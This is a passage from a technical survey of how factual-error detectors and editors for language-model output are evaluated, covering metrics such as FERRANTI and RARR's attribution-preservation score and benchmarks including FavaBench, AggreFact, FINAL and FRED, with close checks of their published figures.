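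Metrics that give unchanged text a high score are useful when the text was already correct. *FactCorrector* (2026) uses ROUGE, BLEU and BLEURT to compare its output with the original response when that response is known to be true, and a language model also judges whether the two are equivalent. These comparisons check for over-editing. For responses that need correcting, *FactCorrector* measures repair by reporting factual precision before and after.

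Min and colleagues tried to separate the parts of an edit in a small experiment of their own. One score compares the words that the editor removed or kept with those that a person removed or kept. Another compares only the newly added words. Changing Barcelona to Madrid would get full marks on the first and zero on the second. They also measure how much closer the edit brings the text to the human version in meaning:

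similarity gain = max(0, [s(G, E) − s(G, X)] / [1 − s(G, X)])

Here X is the original, E the editor's version, G the human version, and s a similarity score between 0 and 1. An editor that returns the original unchanged gets zero.

The location score needs a baseline. On ChatGPT's biographies, copying the input scored 38.8 out of 100, and randomly dropping or replacing a quarter of the words scored 45.5. ChatGPT, editing with passages from Wikipedia, scored 43.9, which is lower than the random changes. For added words, ChatGPT scored 16.8 and the random changes scored 0.1. When the prompt also included human labels marking which claims were false, ChatGPT's scores rose to 63.5 for location and 28.3 for added words.

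### Scoring each edit by type

Researchers who build grammar checkers have long scored individual edits. Their standard tool is ERRANT, which Bryant, Felice and Briscoe published in 2017. It lines up the original sentence with the system's correction and with a human one, extracts the differences, and assigns each a type such as verb tense or noun number. If a person changes "go" in "She go home yesterday" to "went" and a system changes it to "goes", ERRANT can count the system's edit as right for detection and wrong for correction. It can report both results for each type of error.

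Gao, Wan and colleagues adapted ERRANT to factual errors and called the result FERRANTI. It works in three steps:

1. **Alignment.** FERRANTI lines up the original summary with the system's output, and separately with the human correction, and extracts the edits from each pair. It merges adjacent changes into one edit.
2. **Classification.** Rules based on grammar give each edit two labels. One describes its form: adding missing words, replacing wrong ones or removing unnecessary ones. The other describes its content, with eleven categories that include names and other nouns, verbs, negation, pronouns, linking words and numbers.
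3. **Comparison.** An edit that appears in both sets is a true positive. One that only the system made is a false positive, and one that only the person made is a false negative.

FERRANTI then calculates precision (P), recall (R) and F0.5 for each category. F0.5 is a variant of F1 that gives precision more weight, in order to penalise over-editing:

F0.5 = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R)

Suppose a summary contains the sentence "Laura lent Paul 15 dollars" and the correct amount is 30. A system that changes it to "Anna lent Paul 30 dollars" has made one correct edit and one harmful edit. Its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 1, which gives an F1 of 0.67 and an F0.5 of 0.56. If the system had changed 15 to 20 instead, FERRANTI would have counted both a false positive and a false negative, with no credit for finding the error.

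The correctors that Gao, Wan and colleagues tested did badly, with a best overall F0.5 of 15.7 out of 100 on SAMSum and 10.3 on DialogSum. They were mostly built on BART, PEGASUS and T5, which are older and smaller than today's chatbots, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. On SAMSum, the correctors that rewrote whole summaries scored above zero only on errors in nouns, verbs, pronouns and numbers, and fixed none in negation or linking words. The best score on number errors, 50, came from a system whose training examples included deliberately swapped numbers.

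FERRANTI also exposed a fault in how people had been evaluating correctors. Gao, Wan and colleagues trained some correctors with human-written summaries of the dialogue as targets instead of minimal corrections. These correctors usually got the best results on FactCC and the other factuality metrics, but they scored low on FERRANTI because they made many edits unrelated to the errors.

FERRANTI's main weakness is that it relies on only one human correction per summary. If the person deleted a false phrase and the system replaced it with a true one, FERRANTI counts the replacement as an error. Gao, Wan and colleagues acknowledge that using more than one reference per summary might be better.

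### Attribution and preservation

Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, score edits without any human correction. RARR is an editing system that searches the web for evidence about a passage and revises the parts that disagree with it. Its evaluation combines two quantities:

- **Attribution** is the share of sentences in the revised text that the retrieved evidence fully supports, as judged by people.
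- **Preservation** is 1 − (edit distance / length of the original), with a minimum of zero. Edit distance is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. If people judge that the revision doesn't completely keep the original intent, preservation is zero.

The final score is the harmonic mean of attribution and preservation. In one example, a passage describes an Indian pay commission, its chairman and its creation in 2014, and wrongly dates its report to 2016. RARR changed 2016 to 2015 and scored 100% on both measures. EFEC, the corrector from Thorne and Vlachos, cut the passage to one sentence saying the commission was created in 2014. That edit also scored 100% on attribution, but zero on preservation.

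The two systems differ in the same way on average. On answers that Google's PaLM model wrote to factual questions, attribution started at 35.4%. EFEC raised it to 48.3% and RARR to 43.4%, so EFEC would rank higher on attribution alone. But preservation was 10.4% for EFEC and 83.1% for RARR, and their combined scores were 17.1 and 57.0.

An editor that changes nothing would have perfect preservation and keep the original attribution of 35.4%, for a combined score of 52.3. That is three times EFEC's score and less than five points below RARR's. On a set of dialogue answers with a starting attribution of 13.2%, it would score only 23.3, against 41.5 for RARR. Papers should therefore always report the combined score of the unedited text beside the editor's.

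Even a perfect edit can score below 100. When Gao, Dai and colleagues edited 30 passages by hand until the evidence supported everything in them, preservation was 88% and the combined score was 93.6. A passage that is wrong throughout needs many changes, and each one lowers the preservation score.

Attribution also depends on the evidence being right and relevant. RARR found a page about reruns of the series *In the Heat of the Night* and changed its network from NBC, which was correct, to MeTV. In another passage, it corrected the number of fingers on Homer Simpson's hand from five to four but left the conclusion that he could count to five on one hand. Gao, Dai and colleagues therefore also checked whether PaLM could still extract the right answer from the revised text. Accuracy rose by about 5% on the factual questions and fell slightly on questions that needed several steps of reasoning.

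### Human judgement of each edit

People can also judge the edits directly. Mishra and colleagues sampled 50 outputs from each of two systems and asked annotators how many of the edits were correct according to the retrieved documents. This method can credit a valid correction that nobody wrote down in advance. But it measures only the precision of the edits, so an editor that fixes one error correctly and misses ten others gets 100%. An evaluation also has to report how many errors remain in the text.

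Human checking is expensive and not always reliable. Min and colleagues paid about $4 to have one biography split into claims and checked. When two people labelled the same claims, they agreed on 88% to 96% of them, depending on which model wrote the text.

*Averaging Bias* (2026) lists errors in sentences that people had labelled faithful. One sentence refers to Resolution 20-0386, while the source has 21-0386. Five language-model judges all flagged a problem in each case, and a manual review confirmed the errors. A judge that disagrees with human labels is therefore sometimes right, so correlation with those labels is an imperfect test of judges.

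### The four editors under the other metrics

To apply the remaining metrics to the ten-claim passage, assume that each claim is a sentence of ten equally long words, and that repairing or breaking a claim replaces one word with a completely different one. The reference correction repairs all three false claims. Human graders judge that every version keeps the original intent, except the one with a single claim left.

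| Editor | ROUGE-1 | RARR's combined score | F0.5 over edits | Edits judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0 | None made |
| Repairs all three | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 3 of 3 |
| Deletes all three | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0 | 3 of 3 |
| Keeps one true claim | 0.18 | 0 | 0 | 3 of 9 |
| Repairs three, breaks one | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 3 of 4 |

ROUGE-1 gives all four editors different scores, but its scores for the perfect repair and the one that added a new falsehood are nearly the same. F0.5 over edits separates those two well, but it gives both editors that deleted text a zero, the same score as no editing. Human judgement of the edits identifies the harmful changes but rates deletion and repair as equally good.

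RARR's combined score, the harmonic mean of attribution and preservation, is the same whether an editor deletes the three false claims or leaves them in. Leaving them in gives 70% attribution and 100% preservation, and deleting them swaps the two percentages.

The choice of reference matters just as much. If the person had deleted the three false claims instead of repairing them, the deleting editor would score 1.00 on ROUGE-1 and the repairing editor would score 0.82. The repairing editor's F0.5 would fall from 1.00 to zero.

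Counting what happened to the claims distinguishes all four editors without a formula. The perfect editor repaired three false claims and kept all seven true ones. The second deleted three and kept seven, the third deleted three and lost six true claims, and the fourth repaired three but turned one true claim into a falsehood. Whether the second or the fourth did better depends on the reader. The fourth scores higher on both RARR's score and the penalised FActScore, but someone who will act on the text may prefer a missing fact to a false one.

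## What detectors and editors do on errors found in real text

Mishra and colleagues collected the answers in FavaBench from ChatGPT and the 7B and 70B versions of Llama2-Chat. They took some questions from a public collection of chatbot prompts and wrote others, including a request to explain how New York and Basque cheesecakes differ. Two annotators checked each answer against the top ten results of a Google search. Of the roughly 1,000 answers, 902 served as test passages.

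Mishra and colleagues' own checker, FAVA, detects and edits errors in one pass. It takes a passage and five Wikipedia documents, then reproduces the passage with each error tagged by type, adding a replacement where a few words can fix the error. They built it by training Llama2-Chat 7B on about 35,000 passages into which ChatGPT and GPT-4 had inserted errors.

### FAVA's scores by type

FAVA's binary F1 was 79.6 on ChatGPT's answers and 80.3 on Llama2-Chat 70B's. Its scores for individual error types were much lower. On ChatGPT's answers, F1 was 25.0 for relation errors and 16.7 for invented things.

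An earlier version of the paper, with 364 test passages, reports the same F1 for these two types and slightly different totals. It also gives the precision and recall behind each score. These are FAVA's on ChatGPT's answers:

| Error type | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | 35.4 | 55.2 | 43.1 |
| Relation | 20.0 | 33.3 | 25.0 |
| Contradictory sentence | 46.2 | 75.0 | 57.1 |
| Invented | 10.0 | 50.0 | 16.7 |
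| Subjective | 75.0 | 66.7 | 70.5 |
| Unverifiable | 30.0 | 42.9 | 35.3 |
| Any error (binary) | 69.1 | 90.0 | 78.2 |

FAVA correctly labelled half of the invented things, but its F1 was only 16.7 because nine in ten of the sentences it labelled as invented contained nothing invented. The training data may be partly responsible, since invented things made up 14.6% of the inserted errors that FAVA learned from but only 4.6% of the errors in ChatGPT's answers.

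Any error that FAVA labeled correctly was also flagged, so FAVA flagged at least 50% of invented things. The share could have been much higher, since FAVA flagged 90% of all faulty sentences under some label. It could also have been exactly 50%, because invented things were so rare that half of them could all be among the 10% of faulty sentences that FAVA missed. On Llama2-Chat's answers, where invented things were five times as common, the same reasoning gives a minimum of only 31%.

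These recall figures were probably computed from very few sentences. The paper reports recall for three detectors on ChatGPT's answers, and all three figures are multiples of one fourteenth for invented things and of one twelfth for relation errors. If the test contained just 14 invented things and 12 relation errors, the 95% interval for FAVA's recall would run from 23% to 77% on invented things and from 10% to 65% on relation errors.

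Mishra and colleagues attribute FAVA's trouble with invented and unverifiable statements partly to its use of only five documents, which are often too few to check such claims. Their annotators also disagreed more on these two types, which may have lowered the scores further.

ChatGPT did worse than FAVA, especially at naming error types. Mishra and colleagues gave it definitions of the six types and two worked examples, and in one variant they added the retrieved documents. With the documents, its binary F1 on ChatGPT's answers was 64.8 and its average over types was 24.4, while FAVA scored 78.2 and 46.5 in the same test.

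FAVA's binary F1 was 78.2 on ChatGPT's answers and 80.6 on Llama2-Chat's, but some of that may come from the base rate, the share of sentences that contain errors. If ChatGPT without documents picked out faulty sentences at least as well as chance, the base rate was no higher than its precision, which was 35.1% on ChatGPT's answers and 59.2% on Llama2-Chat's. Flagging every sentence would then have given an F1 of at most 52 and 74, so FAVA's lead is comfortable on ChatGPT's answers but possibly only six points on Llama2-Chat's.

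### Discrepancies in the published figures

The paper defines its summary score as the simple mean of the six F1 scores, but the published averages don't match that formula. FAVA's published averages are 48.1 on ChatGPT's answers and 47.2 on Llama2-Chat 70B's, while the six scores listed beside them average about 44.8 and 41.1.

The earlier version suggests why. In it, ChatGPT without documents has an overall precision of 13.0 and recall of 33.6 on ChatGPT's answers. Their harmonic mean is 18.8, which is exactly the average in the table. The other averages also match their harmonic means, to within rounding. The column is therefore almost certainly a pooled score, in which entity errors count most because they are nearly half of the total.

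The paper also breaks down the errors by type in two places, and the figures conflict. In the earlier version, unverifiable statements make up 18.7% of ChatGPT's errors and 5.1% of Llama2-Chat's in a main-text table, but 40.3% of the annotated errors in an appendix table. A figure for both models combined should fall between the two separate figures, but the appendix figure falls outside that range for all six error types.

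Overall recall is roughly the average of the recall for each error type, weighted by that type's share of the errors, so we can use it to check which table describes the test data. For ChatGPT without documents, tested on ChatGPT's answers, the main table's shares give an overall recall of 32% and the appendix's give 20%. The published figure is 33.6%, so the main table is the one to use. It is unclear what the appendix table counts.

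### Editing biographies

To test editing, Mishra and colleagues had five systems revise biographies written by ChatGPT and by two versions of Alpaca, a small open model. The first row below gives the FActScore of the unedited text, and the other rows give the change after editing.

| Editor | ChatGPT's text | Alpaca 13B's text | Alpaca 7B's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 66.7 | 42.5 | 38.8 |
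| ChatGPT | −8.1 | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| ChatGPT with retrieval | −4.0 | +1.4 | +0.4 |
| Llama2-Chat 13B | −14.1 | −19.8 | −20.2 |
| Llama2-Chat 13B with retrieval | −8.0 | +6.1 | −6.6 |
| FAVA | +3.3 | +9.3 | +4.4 |

Editing made the text less accurate in nine of the fifteen cases, and FAVA was the only editor that improved all three sets. FAVA deletes most types of error instead of replacing them, so some of its gain could come from shorter biographies.

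ChatGPT with retrieval flagged 93.1% of the faulty sentences in ChatGPT's FavaBench answers, slightly more than FAVA did, but its edits lowered the score of ChatGPT's biographies by 4 points. Half of its flags on FavaBench were false alarms, and a system that acts on false alarms changes text that was already correct. Mishra and colleagues also found that ChatGPT labelled too many statements as contradictory or subjective, and both kinds of error are usually fixed by deleting the text.

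The evidence mattered as much as the editor. With one retrieved document, FAVA raised the score of Alpaca 13B's biographies by 1.7 points. With five documents, the gain was 4.5 points, and replacing one of them with the introduction of an article about the person raised it to 7.6. Also placing the most relevant documents closest to the text brought the gain to the full 9.3 points.

In the human check of 50 outputs per system, FAVA also did better than ChatGPT with retrieval.

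| System | Errors marked per passage | Detections correct | Edits correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with retrieval | 1.9 | 23.9% | 17.2% |
| FAVA | 2.4 | 55.7% | 63.5% |

FAVA's edits were right more often than its detections. This is possible because a detection counted only if it named the right error type. If a system labeled an invented film a contradiction and deleted it, the edit could be correct even though the detection was wrong. More than a third of FAVA's edits were still wrong.

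### Summaries of news articles

FavaBench's results for each error type depend on whether the detector names the type correctly. AggreFact avoids this by sorting yes-or-no flags by error type. Tang and colleagues assembled it from nine earlier sets of annotated summaries. The summaries come from two news datasets: CNN/DM, where they stay close to the article's wording, and XSum, where they paraphrase more freely.

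Tang and colleagues divide errors into intrinsic ones, which misstate something in the article, and extrinsic ones, which add something that isn't in it. They also distinguish errors in a noun phrase, errors in a predicate (the verb and what goes with it), and sentences that are wrong as a whole.

The next table gives flag recall for three detectors. SummaC-ZS uses a model that predicts whether one sentence follows from another, and QAFactEval generates questions and compares answers. The third is ChatGPT, prompted to check whether the summary is consistent with the article.

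| Error type (number of summaries) | SummaC-ZS | QAFactEval | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DM, intrinsic noun phrase (183) | 66% | 56% | 56% |
| CNN/DM, intrinsic predicate (60) | 72% | 52% | 45% |
| CNN/DM, extrinsic noun phrase (220) | 82% | 79% | 63% |
| CNN/DM, extrinsic predicate (129) | 72% | 64% | 53% |
| XSum, intrinsic noun phrase (196) | 50% | 67% | 83% |
| XSum, intrinsic predicate (113) | 58% | 75% | 86% |
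| XSum, extrinsic noun phrase (434) | 49% | 55% | 74% |
| XSum, extrinsic predicate (181) | 48% | 70% | 83% |
| XSum, extrinsic sentence (197) | 36% | 79% | 94% |

SummaC-ZS flagged the most errors of every type on CNN/DM and the fewest of every type on XSum. Its lowest figure is for whole sentences with no basis in the article, which seem like the easiest errors to catch. A team that tested SummaC-ZS only on CNN/DM would have had no reason to expect this.

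ChatGPT's detection rate on XSum makes it look better than it is, because it also raised many false alarms. It flagged about 82% of the faulty summaries in the table, but its balanced accuracy was between 60% and 69%, depending on which generation of models had written the summaries. It must therefore also have flagged roughly 45% to 60% of the clean ones.

Overall scores on AggreFact also hide how much detector accuracy differs between summaries from older and newer models. On CNN/DM, QAFactEval had a balanced accuracy of 80% on summaries by the oldest models and 62% on those by BART, PEGASUS and T5, the newest in the collection. The oldest models wrote 70% of the CNN/DM test summaries, so any overall score mostly reflects accuracy on their errors and correct summaries. Tang and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent progress in detection came from catching obvious errors that newer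 models no longer make.

The breakdown by type has the same limitation, since about 90% of its summaries come from models older than BART, PEGASUS and T5, and none come from a large language model such as ChatGPT. It is good evidence that detectors' performance varies by error type, but it can't show which detector would do best on current text.

### Describing each error

A list of error types can't capture every mistake. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) describe a summary that says Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin were both 39 when they went to the Moon, though the article gives Armstrong's age as 38. Marking "39" would be misleading, because the number is right for Aldrin, and marking "both" doesn't explain what is wrong. In their benchmark, FINAL, a model instead describes each error in its own words.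 Another language model then compares these descriptions with the human ones, and the researchers checked this procedure against human judgement.

FINAL contains 1,405 summaries, and 1,121 of them have at least one error, so flagging every summary would give a binary F1 of 0.89. Describing the errors is much harder. Peisakhovsky and colleagues tested Llama-3-405B, GPT-4o, Gemini-Pro and Claude-Sonnet with various prompts, and the best F1 was 0.67.

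The models had two typical weaknesses. They flagged omissions as errors, although the prompt limited them to checking what the summary contained. They also failed to flag statements that were true but absent from the source. In one FINAL example, the article gives only the surnames of two footballers, and the summary adds their first names. A model may miss this addition if the players' full names appeared in its training data.

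This second weakness also affects editing, because an editor that relies on the same model would leave the first names in. That does no harm if the names are right, but the text would still fail a test of faithfulness, and a reader couldn't tell which additions are correct and which are made up.

Making the benchmark also showed how unreliable human labels can be. The summaries came from an older dataset, DeFacto, whose annotators had already explained the errors they found. Peisakhovsky and colleagues had a language model suggest further errors and then checked the suggestions by hand. This raised the number of known errors from 1,627 to 2,131. Of 500 summaries that the original annotators had passed as consistent, 128 contained errors.

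The added errors may make the test somewhat easier for language models, since a language model found them. Errors that neither the people nor the model noticed are still unlabeled, so a system that caught one would lose precision.

### Descriptions of images

*ZINA* extends the approach of FavaBench to image descriptions. Its dataset, VisionHall, has 6,854 descriptions by twelve models, in which 211 annotators marked the errors. The six error types are objects, attributes such as colour, numbers, text visible in the image, relations between objects, and facts such as the name of a place. In GPT-4o's descriptions, 35% of the errors were in attributes, 30% in objects, and only 5% in facts.

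The paper's system, also called ZINA, uses one model to find faulty words and assign a type, and another to review each finding and write a replacement. Ordinary code copies the rest of the description, so nothing outside the marked words can change. GPT-4o lacks this safeguard and in one case made a small over-edit, shortening "ticket vending machine" to "ticket machine".

The table compares ZINA with some of the other models tested. CLIP-S, a standard score for image captions, rates the whole edited description. CLIP-F1, a new score, measures how close the replacements are in meaning to the reference replacements and penalizes missed errors and needless edits.

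| System | Detection F1 | CLIP-S after editing | CLIP-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.8 | 64.0 | 0.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Qwen-32B | 19.1 | 65.3 | 31.1 |
| GPT-4o without the image | 27.0 | 65.7 | 28.0 |
| GPT-4o | 29.4 | 65.6 | 30.2 |
| ZINA | 45.2 | 66.1 | 50.4 |

CLIP-S scores are nearly the same for a system that finds almost nothing and for the best system, because most of each description stays the same whatever the editor does. CLIP-F1 scores differ widely, and they rank the systems slightly differently than detection scores do. LLaVA-NeXT-Qwen-32B was ten points behind GPT-4o on detection but scored slightly higher on CLIP-F1.

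GPT-4o's detection F1 fell by only 2.4 points when the image was removed, because every system also received a detailed human-written description of the image, which made the task largely a comparison of two texts. Anyone checking descriptions of new images won't have such a reference and should expect lower scores. The editing samples contain inserted errors, so only the detection scores come from mistakes that models made by accident.

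*MHALO* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found similarly low scores with a longer list of 12 hallucination types, which includes faulty reasoning as well as misperception. It scores how well a detector's marks overlap with the correct ones, and the best of nine models averaged 40.59%. HaloDet-4B, a much smaller model that Cai and colleagues trained for the task, did significantly better. ZINA and FAVA also beat larger general-purpose models after special training, at least on their developers' own benchmarks.

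### Published newspaper corrections

GPT-5.4, the newest model in any of these tests, was tested on human errors. Iwamoto and colleagues collected 234 corrections that the Japanese newspaper publisher Nikkei printed between 2020 and 2023, and made 147 of them into test cases. GPT-5.4 received six worked examples but no search tool. Its F1 was 10.6% for finding the faulty sentence and 16.9% for finding the faulty words. On articles in which the researchers had deliberately swapped words, its F1 was 43.8% and 52.0%.

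Iwamoto and colleagues kept only errors that replacing a word could fix, so the 147 cases leave out the most complicated ones. But all of them had got past the newspaper's checks before publication, and many would be impossible to spot without looking something up. A reader who sees that a company has capital of 30 million yen has no reason to suspect that the figure should be 35 million.

These results don't transfer directly to hallucinations, because people and models make different kinds of mistakes. About a fifth of the corrections involved a wrongly converted Japanese character, a number with the wrong order of magnitude, or a wrong unit or period. When Iwamoto and colleagues looked for these three types among 620 hallucinated answers from two other benchmarks, they found one case. They report scores by type only for the inserted errors, so we can't tell which types GPT-5.4 missed in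 the real corrections.

The detectors tested on real errors in model-written text in FavaBench, AggreFact, FINAL and VisionHall date from early 2025 or earlier. Newer models may well do better, but they may not have improved equally on every error type.

### The case for binary labels

Error types cause enough problems that someone building a checker might reasonably leave them out. FavaBench's annotators agreed less often on an error's exact type (60.3%) than on whether there was an error (75.1%), so a score by type partly measures how well a system reproduces one annotator's choice between two defensible labels. Projects also define the types differently, and rare types have too few examples for a precise score.

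Many checkers only decide whether to let an answer through. If the checker flags an answer, the system withholds it, writes a new one or sends it to a person. The system responds the same way to a wrong date and an invented film, so the type of error makes no difference. By this argument, annotators' time would be better spent on more yes-or-no labels.

This is a good argument against making the detector name error types, but a much weaker one against testing it by type. Measuring flag recall by type requires type labels only in the test set. The detector can still answer yes or no, and its operators can find out whether it misses every invented film.

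Disagreement between annotators distorts flag recall by type less than it distorts F1 by type. Suppose a gate flags 95% of entity errors and no invented things, but 30% of the sentences in the "invented" group are really mislabelled entity errors. The measured flag recall for that group would be 28.5% instead of zero, still far below 95%. Random mislabelling pulls the figures for different types closer together, so it can hide a weak category but is unlikely to create one.

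Having more categories does not always lead to low agreement. Tang and colleagues list agreement for several of their source datasets as kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Crowd workers who labeled sentences yes or no reached 0.34 on XSum and 0.51 on CNN/DM. In another project, two researchers and three graduate students sorted the names and other entities in summaries into four classes and reached 0.81. The tasks differ, but training and a clearly defined unit to label seem to matter at least as much as the number of labels.

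Yes-or-no labels are sometimes wrong. Besides the 128 faulty summaries that DeFacto's annotators had accepted, Tang and colleagues found 100 summaries that different projects had labelled in opposite ways. They had to decide each of these cases themselves.

A yes-or-no decision can also limit the steps that follow it. Peisakhovsky and colleagues had models first decide whether a summary was consistent and list the errors only if it wasn't. This tended to work worse than asking for the errors directly, because the models were too cautious in the first step, which lowered recall. An editor that receives only the summaries flagged as inconsistent can't correct errors in the summaries that were wrongly passed.

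A binary score is enough if all errors do about the same harm and appear in the text the gate checks in the same proportions as in the test. Those proportions can change as soon as someone replaces the model that produces the text. Computing FAVA's flag recall for each error type would require no new annotation, because Mishra and colleagues have released their data and model.

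## Tests with errors inserted on purpose

Test designers who lack examples of a rare error type can insert such errors into correct text. A language model writes the errors and records every change, so the designers know the place, type and correction of each error from the start.

### Writing errors into correct text

Mishra and colleagues made FAVA's training data by inserting errors on purpose. Ecosyste.ms' *FAVA* page, which reproduces the instructions published with the code, shows the steps on a sentence that begins "The Argentine soccer player, Lionel Messi". A model replaces "Argentine" with "American" and adds tags that give the error type, the deleted word and the inserted word. A script then turns the tagged sentence into a training pair that teaches the editor to undo the insertion. It removes the tags and the deleted word to make the faulty passage, "The American soccer player",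 and swaps the tags to make the target answer, where "American" is marked for deletion and "Argentine" for insertion.

ChatGPT confused the error types when Mishra and colleagues asked it to insert several at once, so they inserted one type at a time. They used GPT-4 for invented and unverifiable statements and ChatGPT for the rest. People then graded 50 of the resulting passages on whether the errors followed the definitions of their types and whether they were realistic. Each grade ran from 0 to 2, where 1 meant that at least half of the inserted errors met the standard and 2 meant that all did. The average was 1.66 for following the definitions and 1.36 for being realistic. Passages made in a single step scored 1.1 and 0.9, respectively.

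When a model rewrites a whole answer to make it false, it may also change the style, and a detector could learn to recognise the style instead of the error. *ToolHACE* (2026), a dataset of answers based on the output of software tools, therefore limits each inserted error to a single defined edit. Some of these edits change the tool's output and leave the answer unchanged. For example, if a weather service reports 21 degrees and the answer repeats that figure, changing the report to 12 makes the answer wrong.

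### Filtering out failed insertions

Insertion often goes wrong. Tan, Huang and Wu (2025), in *FRED*, applied the method to answers about company finances and tried six models as inserters. They found four recurring faults:

- The tag gives the wrong type, for example calling a changed year an entity error.
- The "inserted" text is identical to the original.
- The tags are nested in a way the format forbids.
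- The model makes changes outside the tags, so nobody can recover the original passage.

A program can repair the first two faults, but Tan and colleagues discarded passages with either of the others. They checked ten examples for each model by hand, and the number of unfixable faults ranged from one (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemma 2) to seven (Llama 4 Maverick). They built the dataset with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Gemma 2.

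These checks catch broken formatting, but not an "error" that happens to be true or fits another type better. In *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o inserted errors of 11 types, then judged whether each result met the definition and passed 82.3%. When two of the researchers checked a sample of the constructed data for use in a test, only 66.4% met all the criteria. GPT-4o had probably approved many unsuitable items, which would have stayed in the training data because nobody checked it by hand. The automatic filter made little difference to the trained detector, whose average F1 over types was 76.29 with filtering and 75.65 without.

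### FRED's scores by type

Tan and colleagues at the company Pegasi AI presented FRED at a workshop in July 2025. They took correct answers from FinQA and TAT-QA, two collections of questions that require calculations from financial tables and text. Their list of error types adds temporal and numerical errors to Mishra and colleagues' list, and merges invented, subjective and unverifiable statements into one type.

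They trained four small open models to tag and correct the errors, and compared them with OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 mini, which received only a prompt. The paper describes o3 as "also known as GPT-4-o", which is a different OpenAI model, so there is some doubt about which one they tested. These are three of the systems' F1 scores on the financial test:

| Error type | GPT-4.1 mini | o3 | Phi-4, trained on 36,000 examples |
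|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 23.5 | 52.2 | 86.0 |
| Temporal | 24.6 | 83.8 | 93.3 |
| Entity | 19.8 | 63.8 | 92.1 |
| Relation | 55.2 | 46.6 | 88.1 |
| Contradictory | 21.5 | 29.4 | 94.3 |
| Unverifiable | 42.1 | 78.9 | 94.5 |
| Any error (binary) | 77.8 | 90.3 | 97.5 |

GPT-4.1 mini scored below 25 on four of the six types, and o3 scored 29.4 on contradictory statements. These low scores are not visible in the bottom row, where o3 looks nearly as good as the trained Phi-4 and GPT-4.1 mini looks respectable.

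GPT-4.1 mini's binary score of 77.8 isn't good either. A detector that flagged every passage would get the same score if about 64% of the passages were faulty. The published precision and recall show that the true share can't have been much different. With a recall of 98.4% and a precision of 64.3%, GPT-4.1 mini flagged 1.53 passages for every faulty one. It couldn't have flagged more passages than there were, so at most 65% were faulty.

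The editing scores allow a closer estimate. Tan and colleagues used a simplified version of FActScore that doesn't split a text into claims, so the judge seems to have given each passage a single verdict. All 27 editing scores on the financial data match a whole number of passages out of 292, to within a tenth of a point, and the binary recall figures fit 183 faulty passages. If those counts are right, 63% of the passages were faulty and flagging everything would score 77.1. GPT-4.1 mini flagged about 280 of the 292 passages, including 100 of the 109 clean ones. Its balanced accuracy was about 53%, compared with 50% for guessing.

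### Missed errors and wrong labels in FRED

The type scores could be low because the models missed the errors or mislabelled them. o3 labelled only 18.9% of contradictory statements correctly, but it flagged 94.5% of faulty passages and missed about ten. The recall figures suggest that roughly 70 passages contained a contradictory statement. Even if all ten missed passages were among them, o3 would still have flagged about 60 of the 70.

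o3's edits are better evidence than its flags that it noticed the contradictions, because a passage can contain several errors and a flag may be a response to any of them. If o3 had missed every contradictory statement that it didn't label as contradictory, nearly 60 of the 292 passages would still have been wrong after editing, and at most about 80% could have been accurate. Three automatic judges rated 90% to 95% of them accurate. The judges overlook some errors, since they accepted 117 to 128 of the unedited passages when only 109 seem to have been free of errors, but they overlook too few to explain the difference. o3 must have corrected most of these contradictions under another label. It probably labeled many of them as numerical errors, because only 37.2% of the passages it gave that label had a numerical error in the answer key. A false statement about a company's finances often contains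 a false figure, so either label may be reasonable.

GPT-4.1 mini's recall of 98.4% doesn't show that it can detect errors, because it also flagged nearly all the clean passages. Its edits had almost no net effect on the accuracy of the financial passages, so labeling can't be the main reason for its low type scores.

### Prompts that assume an error

The prompt may be part of the reason for these false alarms. It begins "Given a passage with factual errors, identify any", although more than a third of the passages had none. A later sentence tells the model to return an error-free passage without tags, but the only worked example contains errors.

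That example has its own faults. The sample answer, about a fictional company called Acme, ends with a sentence dismissing the company's restructuring as a public-relations move. The sentence is tagged as unverifiable, but it doesn't appear in the passage being checked, so a model that followed the example closely might add a false sentence in order to tag it. The prompt also ends with a request for a "paragraph with inserted errors", presumably left over from the step that created the data.

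o3 received the same prompt and wrongly flagged only about 27 of the 109 clean passages, so the wording doesn't force a model to flag everything. It does make the comparison with the trained models unfair. About a third of their training passages were clean, so they had thousands of examples of when to leave a text alone, while o3 and GPT-4.1 mini had none.

The opening words come from the prompt that Mishra and colleagues gave ChatGPT, and may also have contributed to its many false alarms on FavaBench. A simple test would be to run the same model on the same passages with a neutral question, such as whether the passage contains any errors, and compare the false-alarm rates.

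### The best detector was not the best editor

Tan and colleagues ran a second test on passages from FAVA's synthetic data, using models trained on the same collection. The next table gives binary F1 and the share of passages judged accurate after editing. The three editing scores in each set come from GPT-4 Turbo, o3-mini and Llama Scout, in that order.

| System | FAVA data: binary F1 | FAVA data: after editing | Financial data: binary F1 | Financial data: after editing |
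|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | – | 34.4 / 34.5 / 41.2 | – | 40.1 / 40.4 / 43.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.3 | 66.9 / 64.2 / 69.6 | 77.8 | 40.1 / 41.1 / 41.8 |
| o3 | 89.7 | 92.6 / 95.3 / 89.9 | 90.3 | 91.0 / 94.5 / 90.4 |
| Phi-4 | 92.1 | 85.1 / 81.1 / 82.4 | 97.5 | 91.4 / 84.6 / 86.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | – | – | 91.1 | 72.9 / 82.5 / 76.7 |

On the FAVA data, Phi-4 was better at detecting errors and o3 was better at editing them, whichever judge scored the edits. The judges included Llama Scout, which comes from a different company than o3, so the editing result doesn't depend only on o3-mini, which might favour a related model.

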